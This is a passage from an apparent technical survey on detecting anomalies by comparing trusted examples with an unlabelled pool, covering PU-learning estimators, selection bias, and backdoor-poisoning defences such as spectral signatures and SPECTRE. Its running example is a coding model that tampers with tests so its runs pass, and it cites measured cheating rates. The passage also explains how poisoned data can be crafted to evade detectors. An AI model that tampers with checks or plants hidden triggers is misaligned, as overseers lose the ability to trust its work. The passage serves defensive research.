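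Suppose the top bin contains 200 of 1,000 trusted examples and 184 of 1,000 pool examples. The ratio is 0.184/0.200 = 0.92, so the estimated anomaly share is 8%. If the true share is 10%, the 184 could be 180 of the pool's 900 ordinary examples and 4 of its 100 anomalies. Without those four anomalies, the ratio would be 0.90 and the estimate would be the correct 10%.

The bound in step 5 penalises small bins:

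upper bound = ratio + (1 + γ) × (√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2m)) / trusted share in the bin

n and m are the numbers of held-back pool and trusted examples, δ is the accepted chance of error, and γ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. The table shows the rule's results for 1,000 examples of each kind with δ = 10%. The last row assumes a much better classifier.

| Top bin | Trusted examples | Pool examples | Ratio | Upper bound |
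| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, with a few anomalies | 200 | 184 | 0.92 | 1.35 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Large, without anomalies | 900 | 810 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The rule selects the bin containing every example over the small bin, so it estimates the share of anomalies as zero. It would select the small bin only with about 19,000 held-back examples of each kind. This caution is reasonable because the ratio of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.08. BBE needs either a lot of data or a classifier that can put most of the ordinary examples in one bin with no anomalies.

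The guarantee requires a pure top bin, meaning that above some cutoff there are ordinary examples but no anomalies. The classifier may be wrong about everything below that cutoff. The error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smaller sample size, and it is larger if the pure bin contains few of the trusted examples. If no bin is pure, the method still converges, but to an anomaly share that is too low.

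### Retraining the classifier

Garg and colleagues combine BBE with their method for picking likely anomalies from the pool, which needs the share as an input. After a warm-up (100 passes through the data in the main experiments), they re-estimate the share with BBE before each training pass. A better estimate brings the number of ordinary-looking examples that the method sets aside closer to the correct number, which improves the classifier and makes the top bin purer.

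The warm-up matters because early estimates of the ordinary share are often close to 1, and using them would set aside the whole pool. Without the warm-up, one network learned nothing when trained to tell dogs from cats.

The table shows the average error in percentage points for pools that were half ordinary and half anomalous. DEDPUL is an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts a classifier's outputs without retraining it, and KM2 compares the two samples without a classifier.

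| Data and classifier | BBE with retraining | BBE alone | DEDPUL | Elkan and Noto | KM2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network (ResNet) | 2.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, simpler network | 22.5 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 37.2 | 16.8 |
| Dogs and cats, ResNet | 7.8 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 33.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Digits, overlapping classes | 3.5 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
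| Film reviews, language model (BERT) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 12.0 | not tested |

Retraining gave the lowest error in five of the six rows, even though the researchers gave BBE alone, DEDPUL, and Elkan and Noto's method an advantage by using true labels to decide when to stop training them. In the test with overlapping classes, the ordinary digits were 0 to 7 and the anomalous digits were 3 to 9. Irreducibility still holds there because 0, 1 and 2 are never anomalous. In the second row, the simpler network classified the photographs poorly, and retraining made the estimate worse.

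### Estimates when anomalies are rare

An error of 2.6 points is small when the true share is 50%, but it would be too large to detect a share of 1%. Garg and colleagues also varied the share, but they left out results for pools with few anomalies on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews because every method gave trivial estimates there.

Lin and Long tested estimators on simulated data with anomaly shares from 1% to 99%, using 3,000 trusted examples and 3,000 in the pool. Scott's earlier estimator overestimated the share when it was near zero, and its results depended on how it happened to split the data. Lin and Long's own two versions were more stable, but in a further test all the estimates varied more when anomalies were rarer.

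Lin and Long also tested their two estimators with a database of 2,453 proteins that carry substances across cell membranes as the trusted set, and 4,906 other database entries as the pool. A manual check had found that 92.9% of the pool was not this kind of protein. The estimators gave 94% and 96%. In theory both estimate a lower bound on the true share, but both came out above it, so a single estimate without a confidence bound doesn't show that at least that share of the pool is anomalous.

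The share is even harder to estimate in the coding case. If the developer holds back 100 of the 200 checked runs, and a classifier puts 90% of honest runs and no tampered ones in its top bin, the estimated share has a standard error of more than three percentage points. With that much error, the developer could notice cheating in 30% of runs, the rate METR found on RE-Bench, but not in 1%.

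## What if the trusted examples are easier than the rest?

Comparing the trusted set with the pool works if the trusted runs are a random sample of honest runs, but they rarely are, because people can vouch only for work they understand. In the coding case, the reviewers picked short, simple runs, while the 10,000 unread runs include long repairs that few people could follow.

Trusted-pool shift is a difference, unrelated to anomalies, between the trusted examples and the ordinary examples in the pool. Erik Jenner and his collaborators list it as one way anomaly detection problems differ, and want to know how much harder it makes them. The shift can be severe enough to reverse a detector's ranking.

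### A classifier that flags the wrong runs

Suppose that 5% of the unread runs are tampered, and that the model tampers mostly on easy tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted runs | 90% | 10% |
| Honest runs in the pool | 50% | 50% |
| Tampered runs in the pool | 80% | 20% |
| All runs in the pool | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| Pool share divided by trusted share | 0.57 | 4.85 |
| Tampered share of pool runs | 7.8% | 2.1% |

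A classifier that uses only task difficulty learns that hard runs typically come from the pool. It flags the 4,850 hard runs, of which 100 are tampered, and passes the 5,150 easy ones, of which 400 are tampered. Its AUROC is 0.35, worse than guessing. If half of the trusted runs had been hard, the ratio of pool share to trusted share would have been 1.03 for easy tasks and 0.97 for hard ones. The AUROC would then have been 0.65.

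More trusted runs of the same kind would not help, because this is not a sampling error. With a shift, the ratio that the classifier learns has an extra factor:

pool density / trusted density = shift × (1 − π + πr)

shift = density among honest pool runs / trusted density

The part in brackets gives the correct ranking. In the example, it is 1.03 for easy tasks and 0.97 for hard ones. The shift differs much more, at 0.56 for easy tasks and 5 for hard ones, so it determines the order.

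Giving the classifier better features has limited benefit. The same ratio equals shift × (1 − π) / (chance that the run is honest). Since the shift is nine times as large for hard tasks, an easy run outranks a hard run with no sign of tampering only if the easy run's chance of being honest is below one in nine. An easy run that is 85% likely to have been tampered with would therefore still rank below thousands of honest hard runs.

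The shift also makes the other tools unreliable. The smallest anomaly share that fits these data is 43% (1 − 0.57), although the true share is 5%. A threshold that flags half of the hard runs and none of the easy ones has a false alarm rate of 5% on the trusted set but 25% on the honest runs in the pool.

A developer might notice such a large shift. If there were no shift and at most 5% of the pool were tampered, hard runs could make up at most 14.5% of the pool, but here they make up 48.5%. To make this argument, the developer needs an upper limit on the anomaly share from outside the data, because the data would also fit a pool in which nearly half of the runs are tampered.

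### Modelling how people chose the trusted examples

Most PU methods assume that labeled examples are "selected completely at random", meaning that every ordinary example has the same chance of being labeled. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that this is equivalent to assuming the labeled examples have the same distribution as their whole class.

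*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) proposes a weaker condition called "selected at random". An ordinary example's chance of being labeled, called its propensity score, may depend on its features, but ordinary examples with the same features must have the same chance. In the coding case, the reviewers may prefer easy tasks, but among honest runs on hard tasks they must not prefer those that look less suspicious in ways the features don't capture.

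Elkan and Noto's correction divides by the same label frequency c for every run. If the trusted examples are easier than the rest, each run needs its own divisor. This correction is simple when the propensity scores are known, because each run's divisor is its propensity score.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted runs | 180 | 20 |
| Unread honest runs | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Unread tampered runs | 400 | 100 |
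| Propensity score | 3.65% | 0.42% |
| Estimated chance of honesty, using c for all runs | 164% | 20% |
| Estimated chance of honesty, using the propensity score | 92% | 98% |

Bekker and colleagues also use the scores in training. A trusted run with propensity score e stands for 1/e honest runs, of which 1/e − 1 are in the unlabeled pool. Each trusted run therefore counts as honest with weight 1/e. A copy of it, with negative weight 1 − 1/e, counts as tampered, to cancel the honest runs that the method would otherwise treat as tampered. An easy trusted run stands for about 27 runs and a hard one for about 239. The loss is unbiased if the scores are right. If they are too low, the method overestimates how common honest runs are, so it will tend to miss tampering.

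The scores are usually unknown, but Bekker and colleagues show that a model can learn them if they depend on only some of the features, for example because the reviewers could not see the rest. Their method alternates between two models. One estimates the probability that each unread run is honest, and the other learns which of the probably honest runs people tend to label. Each then improves the other's training data.

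The researchers tested the method on eight data sets with added artificial features that determined the labeling. It ranked examples significantly better than two methods that assumed random selection, and those two sometimes did worse than treating all unlabeled examples as the other class. The evidence that the method recovers the propensity scores is less convincing. The researchers describe mean squared errors below 0.1 as very accurate, but the true scores lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so guessing 0.5 every time would also have kept the error below 0.1. The near-zero errors on many data sets are better evidence. In the coding case, the propensity scores are also far lower, at 0.4% to 4%, and the developer isn't told which features the reviewers relied on.

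One kind of labeling bias doesn't harm ranking. Bekker and Davis describe the case in which people are less likely to label an example the more it resembles the other class. An example's chance of being labeled is its propensity score times its chance of being ordinary, so if both rise together, ranking by the product gives the same order as ranking by the chance of being ordinary. This would apply if reviewers avoided suspicious-looking runs, but it doesn't apply if they avoid hard runs, because in the example hard runs are less likely to have been tampered with than easy ones.

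### Importance weighting

Another remedy is to weight the trusted examples so that they resemble the ordinary examples in the pool. Here the weights would be 0.56 for easy runs and 5 for hard ones. Weighting makes estimates less precise because the 20 hard runs would carry half of the total weight. The 200 weighted runs would be about as informative as 72 random ones.

The weights are hard to find. The developer can measure the ratio of pool density to trusted density, but weighting the trusted runs by this ratio over all features would make them match the pool exactly, including its tampering, and leave nothing to detect.

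*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) describes a method by Sakai and Shimizu that avoids this by using two pools. Suppose the reviewers drew their 200 runs from the honest ones in an earlier batch, and the rest of that batch is still available. The weights are the ratio of the new pool's density to the old pool's density. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of runs may change but a run with given features is equally likely to involve tampering in either batch. This assumption fails if the model learned to cheat between the two batches.

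Hammoudeh and Lowd instead assume that tampered runs have the same distribution in the old and new pools, while honest runs may change completely. Their method first compares the trusted runs with the old pool and weights each old run by its estimated chance of having been tampered with. It then trains a classifier for the new pool, using the weighted runs as examples of tampering. The user must know the share of anomalies in each pool.

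Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that only the labeled class changes, which suits their own examples better than it suits tampering. In spam filtering, the labeled class is spam, which changes quickly, and legitimate mail is assumed to stay fixed. In the coding case, tampering would have to stay fixed, but a model that is still learning keeps finding new shortcuts. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that if both classes can change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

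In *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs no assumption about the type of shift, which they say is difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data. The method needs two small data sets from the new distribution, with different, known proportions of the two classes. If the share of anomalies in the new pool were known, the pool could serve as one set and a few checked runs that represent its honest part could serve as the other. The method is useful to a developer who can get some hard runs checked, but it doesn't remove the need to check them.

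### Comparing like with like

If the developer knows that difficulty is the problem, the simplest solution is to compare trusted runs with pool runs of the same difficulty. Within each difficulty level, the trusted runs are again a random sample of honest runs, so the usual comparison is valid. Bekker and colleagues use the same idea to show that learning is possible when selection depends on a few known features with a limited number of values.

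Comparing pool runs with trusted runs gives much weaker evidence for hard runs, which people understand least, than for easy ones. Suppose every tampered run uses the same shortcut, which appears in 7.8% of easy pool runs and 2.1% of hard ones. If the shortcut were honest behaviour, the chance of finding it in none of the 180 easy trusted runs would be about one in two million, but the chance of finding it in none of the 20 hard ones would be 66%.

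The developer must also choose the matching variable carefully, because matching removes whatever that variable reveals about tampering. Matching on the number of test files changed would hide much of the evidence. Even difficulty can be a bad choice if the developer measures it by how often the model passes, since a task on which the model usually cheats would then count as easy. The size of the original human-written fix would be a safer measure.

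Each additional variable multiplies the number of groups. Three difficulty levels, four programming languages and five bug types make 60 groups, with an average of 3.3 trusted runs in each.

### Matched reference samples in particle physics

Particle physicists can often find a sample with more of what they are looking for, but can't label individual events. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, they want to distinguish sprays of particles that began with a quark from those that began with a gluon. They can train a classifier on simulated collisions, where they know which particle started each spray, but it may learn the simulation's mistakes.

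Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, instead train on two mixed samples of real data. If a share f₁ of the first sample and a smaller share f₂ of the second is signal, then:

density in sample 1 / density in sample 2 = (1 − f₁ + f₁r) / (1 − f₂ + f₂r)

Here r is the likelihood ratio of signal to background. The right side rises with r whatever the two shares are, so the ideal classifier for telling the samples apart is also ideal for telling signal from background. The same holds when comparing a trusted set with a pool, which is the special case where f₂ is zero.

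The reference sample can therefore contain some signal, as long as its share is smaller than the untrusted sample's. But this contamination reduces the contrast between the samples. If signal makes up 5% of the untrusted sample and 1% of the reference sample, even a type of event that background never produces is only five times as common in the untrusted sample.

In a test with one simulated feature, Metodiev and colleagues found that the method approached the best possible AUROC when the samples were large and their signal shares were clearly different. The two shares always added to 100%, so the samples could differ far more than a 5% pool and a 1% reference do. Metodiev and colleagues also show how to measure the classifier's performance using two small samples whose signal shares are known. The fraction flagged in each sample gives one equation, and solving the two equations gives the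 catch rate and the false alarm rate.

The theorem requires that signal looks the same in both samples, and that background does too. Physicists searching for a new particle can try to achieve this by taking the reference sample from events whose debris has a combined mass just below or just above the particle's suspected mass. Debris from the particle itself would have a combined mass close to the particle's own, whereas background events are spread smoothly over a wide range of masses. The reference sample should thus contain little signal, and its background should resemble the background in between. The classifier then compares the two samples using features other than mass.

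This breaks down if those features depend on mass. Suppose a feature of background events averages 0 in the lower range, 1 in the middle and 2 in the upper range, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. The reference sample takes half its events from the lower range and half from the upper, so its average is also 1. But a value of 1 is 7.4 times as common in the middle range as in the reference sample. The classifier learns to select such events and produces an excess in the middle even if there is no new particle. Dependence on mass also caused the false discovery in Araz and Spannowsky's test. Physicists can drop these features, transform them to remove the dependence, or use narrower ranges, which leaves fewer reference events.

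A developer could look for a similar reference sample that needs no reviewers. If the model began to tamper at some point in training, runs on the same tasks from shortly before then would have the same mix of difficulty. These earlier runs could contain some tampering, as long as it was rarer than in the later runs and of the same kind. But honest behaviour also changes during training, so features such as the length of a run may reveal when in training it took place, as features in physics reveal the mass. Another option is to rerun the same tasks with the tests locked. This prevents the model from editing the tests but may change its behaviour in other ways, for instance by causing failed attempts to write to a file.

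### Separating harmless change from new behaviour

Other methods try to learn which differences between the trusted set and the pool are harmless. The easiest case is open-set label shift, in which the trusted data consists of known classes and the pool differs only in the proportions of those classes and, possibly, the addition of one new class. The reversal example fits this case, with easy and hard honest runs as the known classes. In principle, a method could estimate what share of the pool each known class makes up and treat the remainder, here 5%, as the new class.

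*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) describes two conditions under which this is possible. Either each known class has some examples that could belong to no other class, or a classifier can separate the new class perfectly from the known ones. The paper's method, CoLOR, also allows the known classes to change, but it requires perfect separation of the new class and a trusted set in which every kind of ordinary example in the pool could appear.

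CoLOR trains several detectors to flag as few trusted examples as possible. Each must also flag a minimum share of the pool, and this minimum differs between detectors. Of the detectors that flag less than 1% of held-back trusted examples, CoLOR chooses the one that flags the most of the pool. In the reversal example, a detector that flagged all hard runs would flag 10% of the trusted set, so CoLOR would reject it. A detector that recognised tampering perfectly would flag 5% of the pool and no trusted runs.

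Within the 1% allowance, a detector could still wrongly flag nearly a tenth of the hard runs. This would add almost 5% of the pool to its alarms, and about half of all its alarms would then be false. If one kind of honest run made up 0.5% of the trusted set and 20% of the pool, the detector could flag every run of that kind.

Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the reversal can also happen to a classifier with more parameters than examples. In a simplified model with a rare new class and a much stronger harmless shift, a standard classifier trained to separate trusted examples from the pool has an AUROC below 0.5, while a simplified version of CoLOR exceeds 0.9. They report that CoLOR clearly outperformed existing methods on photographs and product reviews in which the known classes had shifted.

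*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses distance to separate new conditions from new classes. Its pool has three parts: familiar examples, familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a car in snow, and new classes, such as a deer. An earlier method, WOODS, flags as much of the pool as it can while passing 95% of the trusted examples. This puts the boundary right next to the trusted data, so WOODS wrongly flags the snowy cars.

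Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, pushes the boundary away from the trusted examples. It uses an "energy" score that is low when a classifier's output for one of the known classes is high, and it requires trusted examples to score below the threshold by a wide margin. If the classifier's outputs change only gradually as the input changes, nearby examples will score low too. Bai and colleagues prove that if the margin is large enough, every shifted example within a given distance of a trusted example of its class ends up on the correct side of the boundary.

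They tested different margins on a pool in which half the images were photographs with added noise and a tenth were house numbers, the new class.

| Margin | Noisy photographs classified correctly | House numbers missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

Tolerating more harmless change meant missing more of the new class, and going beyond a margin of −10 brought no further benefit. The first column shows whether the classifier named the right kind of object, not how often noisy photographs caused false alarms. Plots of the energy scores suggest, though, that the noisy photographs moved closer to the clean ones.

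Distance could be misleading in the coding case. An honest redesign of a large program may look nothing like the short repairs that reviewers checked, while a short repair that also skips one test may look almost the same as those repairs. SCONE would then be more likely to flag the redesign than the tampering.

### When two explanations fit the same data

Suppose the model replaced a test's fixed expected value with a calculation in 500 of the unread runs and in none of the trusted runs. Perhaps the fixed values were out of date and the calculations are correct, but the reviewers avoided these runs because the math was too hard. Or perhaps the calculations reproduce the model's wrong answers.

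The trusted set and the pool could be identical in both cases. Any method that uses only these data must then give the runs the same scores in both, although it should pass them in one case and flag them in the other. In a general result of this kind, Chaudhari and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there are problems on which its expected error is at least 50%, even though a perfect classifier exists and the known classes have examples that couldn't belong to any other class.

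None of the remedies solves this problem. If reviewers never choose such runs, the propensity score is zero and there are no trusted runs to weight or match. CoLOR requires that every kind of honest run be possible in the trusted set, which would imply that the 500 runs were tampered with, but the developer doesn't know whether they were. Bekker and colleagues explain that if any example can have any propensity score, a missing label may mean that the example belongs to the other class or only that people were unlikely to choose it. To find out which, the developer needs new information about the runs, for example from a specialist who works through the mathematics in a few of them.

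## What if the anomalies were planted to escape notice?

In most cases so far, nobody chose the anomalies to fool a detector. A coding model alters tests because altered tests pass, and any pattern this leaves in its runs is a side effect. But someone who supplies training data can choose a pattern that is hard to detect. An outsider who contributes some of the 10,000 unread runs could plant a few poisoned examples, which are training examples meant to change what a model learns.

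Planted examples can all be alike, so that each makes the others look normal, as the 80 identical tampered runs did. They can also lie close to ordinary data, and an attacker who knows the detector can choose them to evade it. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, point out that such examples may look ordinary individually, in both size and distance to their neighbours. If many of them deviate slightly in the same direction, they still shift the data set's average.

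The attacker's one constraint is that the planted examples must change the model. The most studied attack is the backdoor, in which the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small mark, to some training images and gives them all the same label, such as "deer". The trained network then classifies almost any image with the mark as a deer. Many defences look for traces of the change in the model.

### Random and targeted contamination

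In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting anomalies that resemble ordinary data does more damage than planting them at random. They trained eleven detectors on sensor readings from a water treatment testbed in normal operation, which they contaminated in one of three ways. They added randomly chosen readings from attacks on the plant, added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, or added slight noise to some of the normal readings. Contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the normal training data. They set all thresholds on clean, labeled data, so the results show only the damage to the detectors themselves.

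| Detector | What it measures | F1 score, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | Local density compared with that of the neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Variation in the angles to the neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
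| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error in reconstruction from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate the reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| MCD | Robust Mahalanobis distance | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random contamination did the most damage overall, and the damage appeared at lower contamination rates. At 1%, it lowered KNN's F1 score from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. Targeted contamination was often milder at low rates, with LOF, KNN and ABOD failing only as the rate rose. Noise made little difference at the one strength tested.

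The likely reason is that random planting covers a wider range of attack readings. For most of the detectors, a rate of 1% means planting about 2,800 of the roughly 38,000 available attack readings. A random choice probably includes some readings from most attacks, whereas the 2,800 closest to normal leave out the more extreme readings, so the detector can still recognise those. At 10%, either strategy plants about 72% of the available readings, so the two contaminated sets are largely the same.

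Ozbek and colleagues warn that this doesn't make random contamination stronger than an optimised attack. Closeness to the overall average is a crude measure of stealth because it doesn't account for what each detector responds to. The random split also favoured near-copies, because it could separate consecutive readings and leave an attack reading in the test data with a close neighbour among the planted ones. This especially harms detectors that rely on neighbours. Isolation forest, the most robust detector, was also one of the weakest. It lost nothing to contamination but missed 42% of attacks even after clean training.

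### A trace in the variance

In the earlier example of masking, the tampered runs escaped a three-sigma rule because they inflated the standard deviation. That inflation is itself a clue. If a share ε of the data has its mean at a distance d from the mean of the rest, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two means, and nothing at right angles to it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find poisoned images:

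1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each label, collect the network's activations on the images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these activations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

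The method fails on raw pixels, where a small mark makes little difference compared with the natural variation between pictures. A network trained on the poisoned data has learned that the mark alone decides the label, so the mark affects its activations much more strongly.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. In their eight main tests with 250 poisoned images, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 of them. After retraining, the trigger caused misclassification about as rarely as it did in a network trained on clean data. The method removed 375 images from each label, so more than nine in ten of the discarded images were clean, but accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

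Their proof shows that the method separates the two groups if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At 5% contamination, a gap of 11σ between the means is enough. At 1%, the guarantee needs 24σ. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, but it reflects a real difficulty: the rarer the planted examples, the less variance they add.

### Quantum entropy scoring

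The direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the attack, because clean images also vary. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 125 poisoned images. The backdoor worked on 63% of test images without any defence, and on 83% after the method of Tran and colleagues removed clean images instead of poisoned ones.

SPECTRE therefore first evens out the natural variation. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust method and uses them to whiten all the data:

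whitened example = covariance^(−1/2) × (example − mean)

After whitening, clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction, so a direction with more variance contains something other than clean data. The covariance used for whitening has to be estimated robustly, because the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data already includes the variance that the planted examples add. Whitening with it would bring every direction to 1 and leave no excess to find. In one test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 123 of them with the robust covariance and 37 with the ordinary one.

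If the attacker used several triggers, several directions may have excess variance. Quantum entropy scoring, introduced by Dong and colleagues, takes all of them into account. In the version used by SPECTRE, the score of a whitened example x is:

score = xᵀQx / trace(Q)

Q = exp(α × (S − I) / (largest variance − 1))

S is the average of xxᵀ over all the whitened examples, I is the identity matrix, and exp is the matrix exponential. The largest variance is the largest eigenvalue of S. The formula is easier to read one direction at a time, using the eigenvectors of S as the directions:

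weight of a direction ∝ exp(α × (variance − 1) / (largest variance − 1))

score = sum of weight × (distance along the direction)²

The weights add up to 1. The parameter α, which is not a target false alarm rate here, controls how much the score concentrates on the strongest directions. If α is 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared overall distance divided by the number of directions. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the strongest direction alone. SPECTRE uses α = 4, which gives the strongest direction about 55 times the weight of a direction without excess variance. The score is named after the problem these weights solve, which is to maximise the sum of two terms. One term is larger when the weights favour directions with high variance, and the other, the entropy, is larger when the weights are spread evenly over many directions.

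For example, clean data might have two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1. One group of planted examples, 8% of the data, lies around (0, 5), and another, 6% of the data, lies around (50, 0), both with the same spread as the clean data. In the raw data, the first feature has a variance of 241 and the second 2.8. The direction of greatest variance therefore lies almost entirely along the first feature, on which the larger planted group looks just like clean data.

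Whitening divides the first feature by 10, which moves the smaller group to (5, 0). The variances about the clean mean are now 2.5 and 3, so the excesses are 1.5 and 2. With α = 4, the exponents are 4 × 1.5/2 = 3 and 4 × 2/2 = 4. Since e³ is 20.1 and e⁴ is 54.6, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

| Whitened example | α = 0 (overall distance) | α = 4 | α → ∞ (strongest direction) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
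| Centre of the larger planted group, (0, 5) | 12.5 | 18.3 | 25 |
| Centre of the smaller planted group, (5, 0) | 12.5 | 6.7 | 0 |
| A somewhat unusual clean example, (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The strongest direction alone misses the smaller group, while α = 4 ranks both groups above the clean example. Overall distance works well here only because the example has two features. With 60 features, the squared distance of a clean example averages 60, with a standard deviation of about 11 if the data is normally distributed. If a planted example is 5 units off in one direction, its squared distance averages 85, which many clean examples also reach.

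Hayase and colleagues found the same trade-off in real activations. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after they removed the highest-scoring ones.

| Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 4 | α → ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500, with one kind of mark | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 250, with two kinds of mark | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 62, with three kinds of mark | 22 | 5 | 5 |

SPECTRE removed nearly every backdoor in the 2021 tests when it used all its steps together. The next table shows how often the trigger still worked after retraining.

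| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Tran and colleagues | SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mark | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One mark | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three marks | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |

SPECTRE needs no trusted examples, but the user has to supply the number of poisoned ones. Estimating a robust covariance for all 4,096 activations would take far more than 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to at most 100 or so directions. The best number of directions depends on the attack. In the worst case, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images with 20 directions and 4% with 100. Choosing the number that gives the highest average score raised the worst case to 87%.

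### Later tests

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ran SPECTRE's published code on CIFAR-10 with other attacks and a 9-layer network instead of a 32-layer one. The table gives the network's accuracy on images with the trigger, so a low value means the backdoor still works. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 87% without a defence. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label.

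| Attack (share poisoned) | No defence | Tran and colleagues | SPECTRE | Khaddaj and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels (1.5%) | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, second trigger (1.5%) | 49.6% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 84.1% |
| Clean-label (5%) | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, simpler version (10%) | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 84.7% |

SPECTRE helped little, and the older method did better in all six tests that have results for both. The reversal suggests that SPECTRE's success in 2021 depended on details of the network and the attacks. According to *PiDAn* (2022), the older method has also performed poorly, removing less than half of the poisoned images from a large photograph collection and less than 30% from a set of traffic signs.

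*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) evaluated detectors in 56 attack settings. The performance of most existing methods varied greatly with the attack and the share of poisoned data, and it was poor when that share was very low or very high, such as 0.05% or 20%. All the existing methods missed one clean-label attack that changes a few images imperceptibly.

### Why every filter needs an assumption

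Khaddaj and colleagues argue that changing the detection method alone would not solve the problem. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The labels were still correct and the pictures were plausible. A network trained on this data learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed its prediction towards "cat". But the same pictures could have come from owners who dress up their cats. The data would be identical in both cases, so no filter could flag the hats only when they were planted.

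Backdoors can arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues made an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to pictures of other things. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data.

The argument doesn't rule out useful filters. It means that each one rests on an assumption about the attack or the clean data, and fails when the assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences in this way:

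| Assumption | When it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned and clean examples have distinct activations | The attacker knows this and makes them overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Important natural features occur in only a few examples |

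They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the network's output on other examples that contain it. A successful backdoor must be strong in this sense, because the trigger controls the network's output only when the training data includes the planted examples. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

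To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and estimated how much each training image affects the prediction for every other image. They then looked for groups of images that strongly support each other, and in most tests removed the 10% with the highest scores. Accuracy on images with the trigger returned to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

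In one test, the assumption failed at first. Half of the poisoned images were enough to create the backdoor, so adding another had little effect and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC of a check on the assumption from 0.609 to 0.993. Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining the effect of the poisoned images, which a user could not do without knowing which images were poisoned.

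This approach also selects examples by their effect, regardless of who produced them. That is reasonable for someone who wants a model without strong shortcuts, but a developer can't use it to determine whether anyone interfered with the data, and it removes its 10% even from a clean data set.

### Setting clean examples against the pool

A trusted set adds information that a filter on the pool alone lacks. Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, uses a small set of clean examples, which need no labels, and trains a network with two opposing aims. One is to make a certain loss small on the clean set, and the other is to make the same loss large on the whole pool. Write A for the average loss on ordinary examples, B for that on poisoned ones and P for that on the pool. If the two aims have equal weight and the clean set matches the ordinary part of the pool, training minimises:

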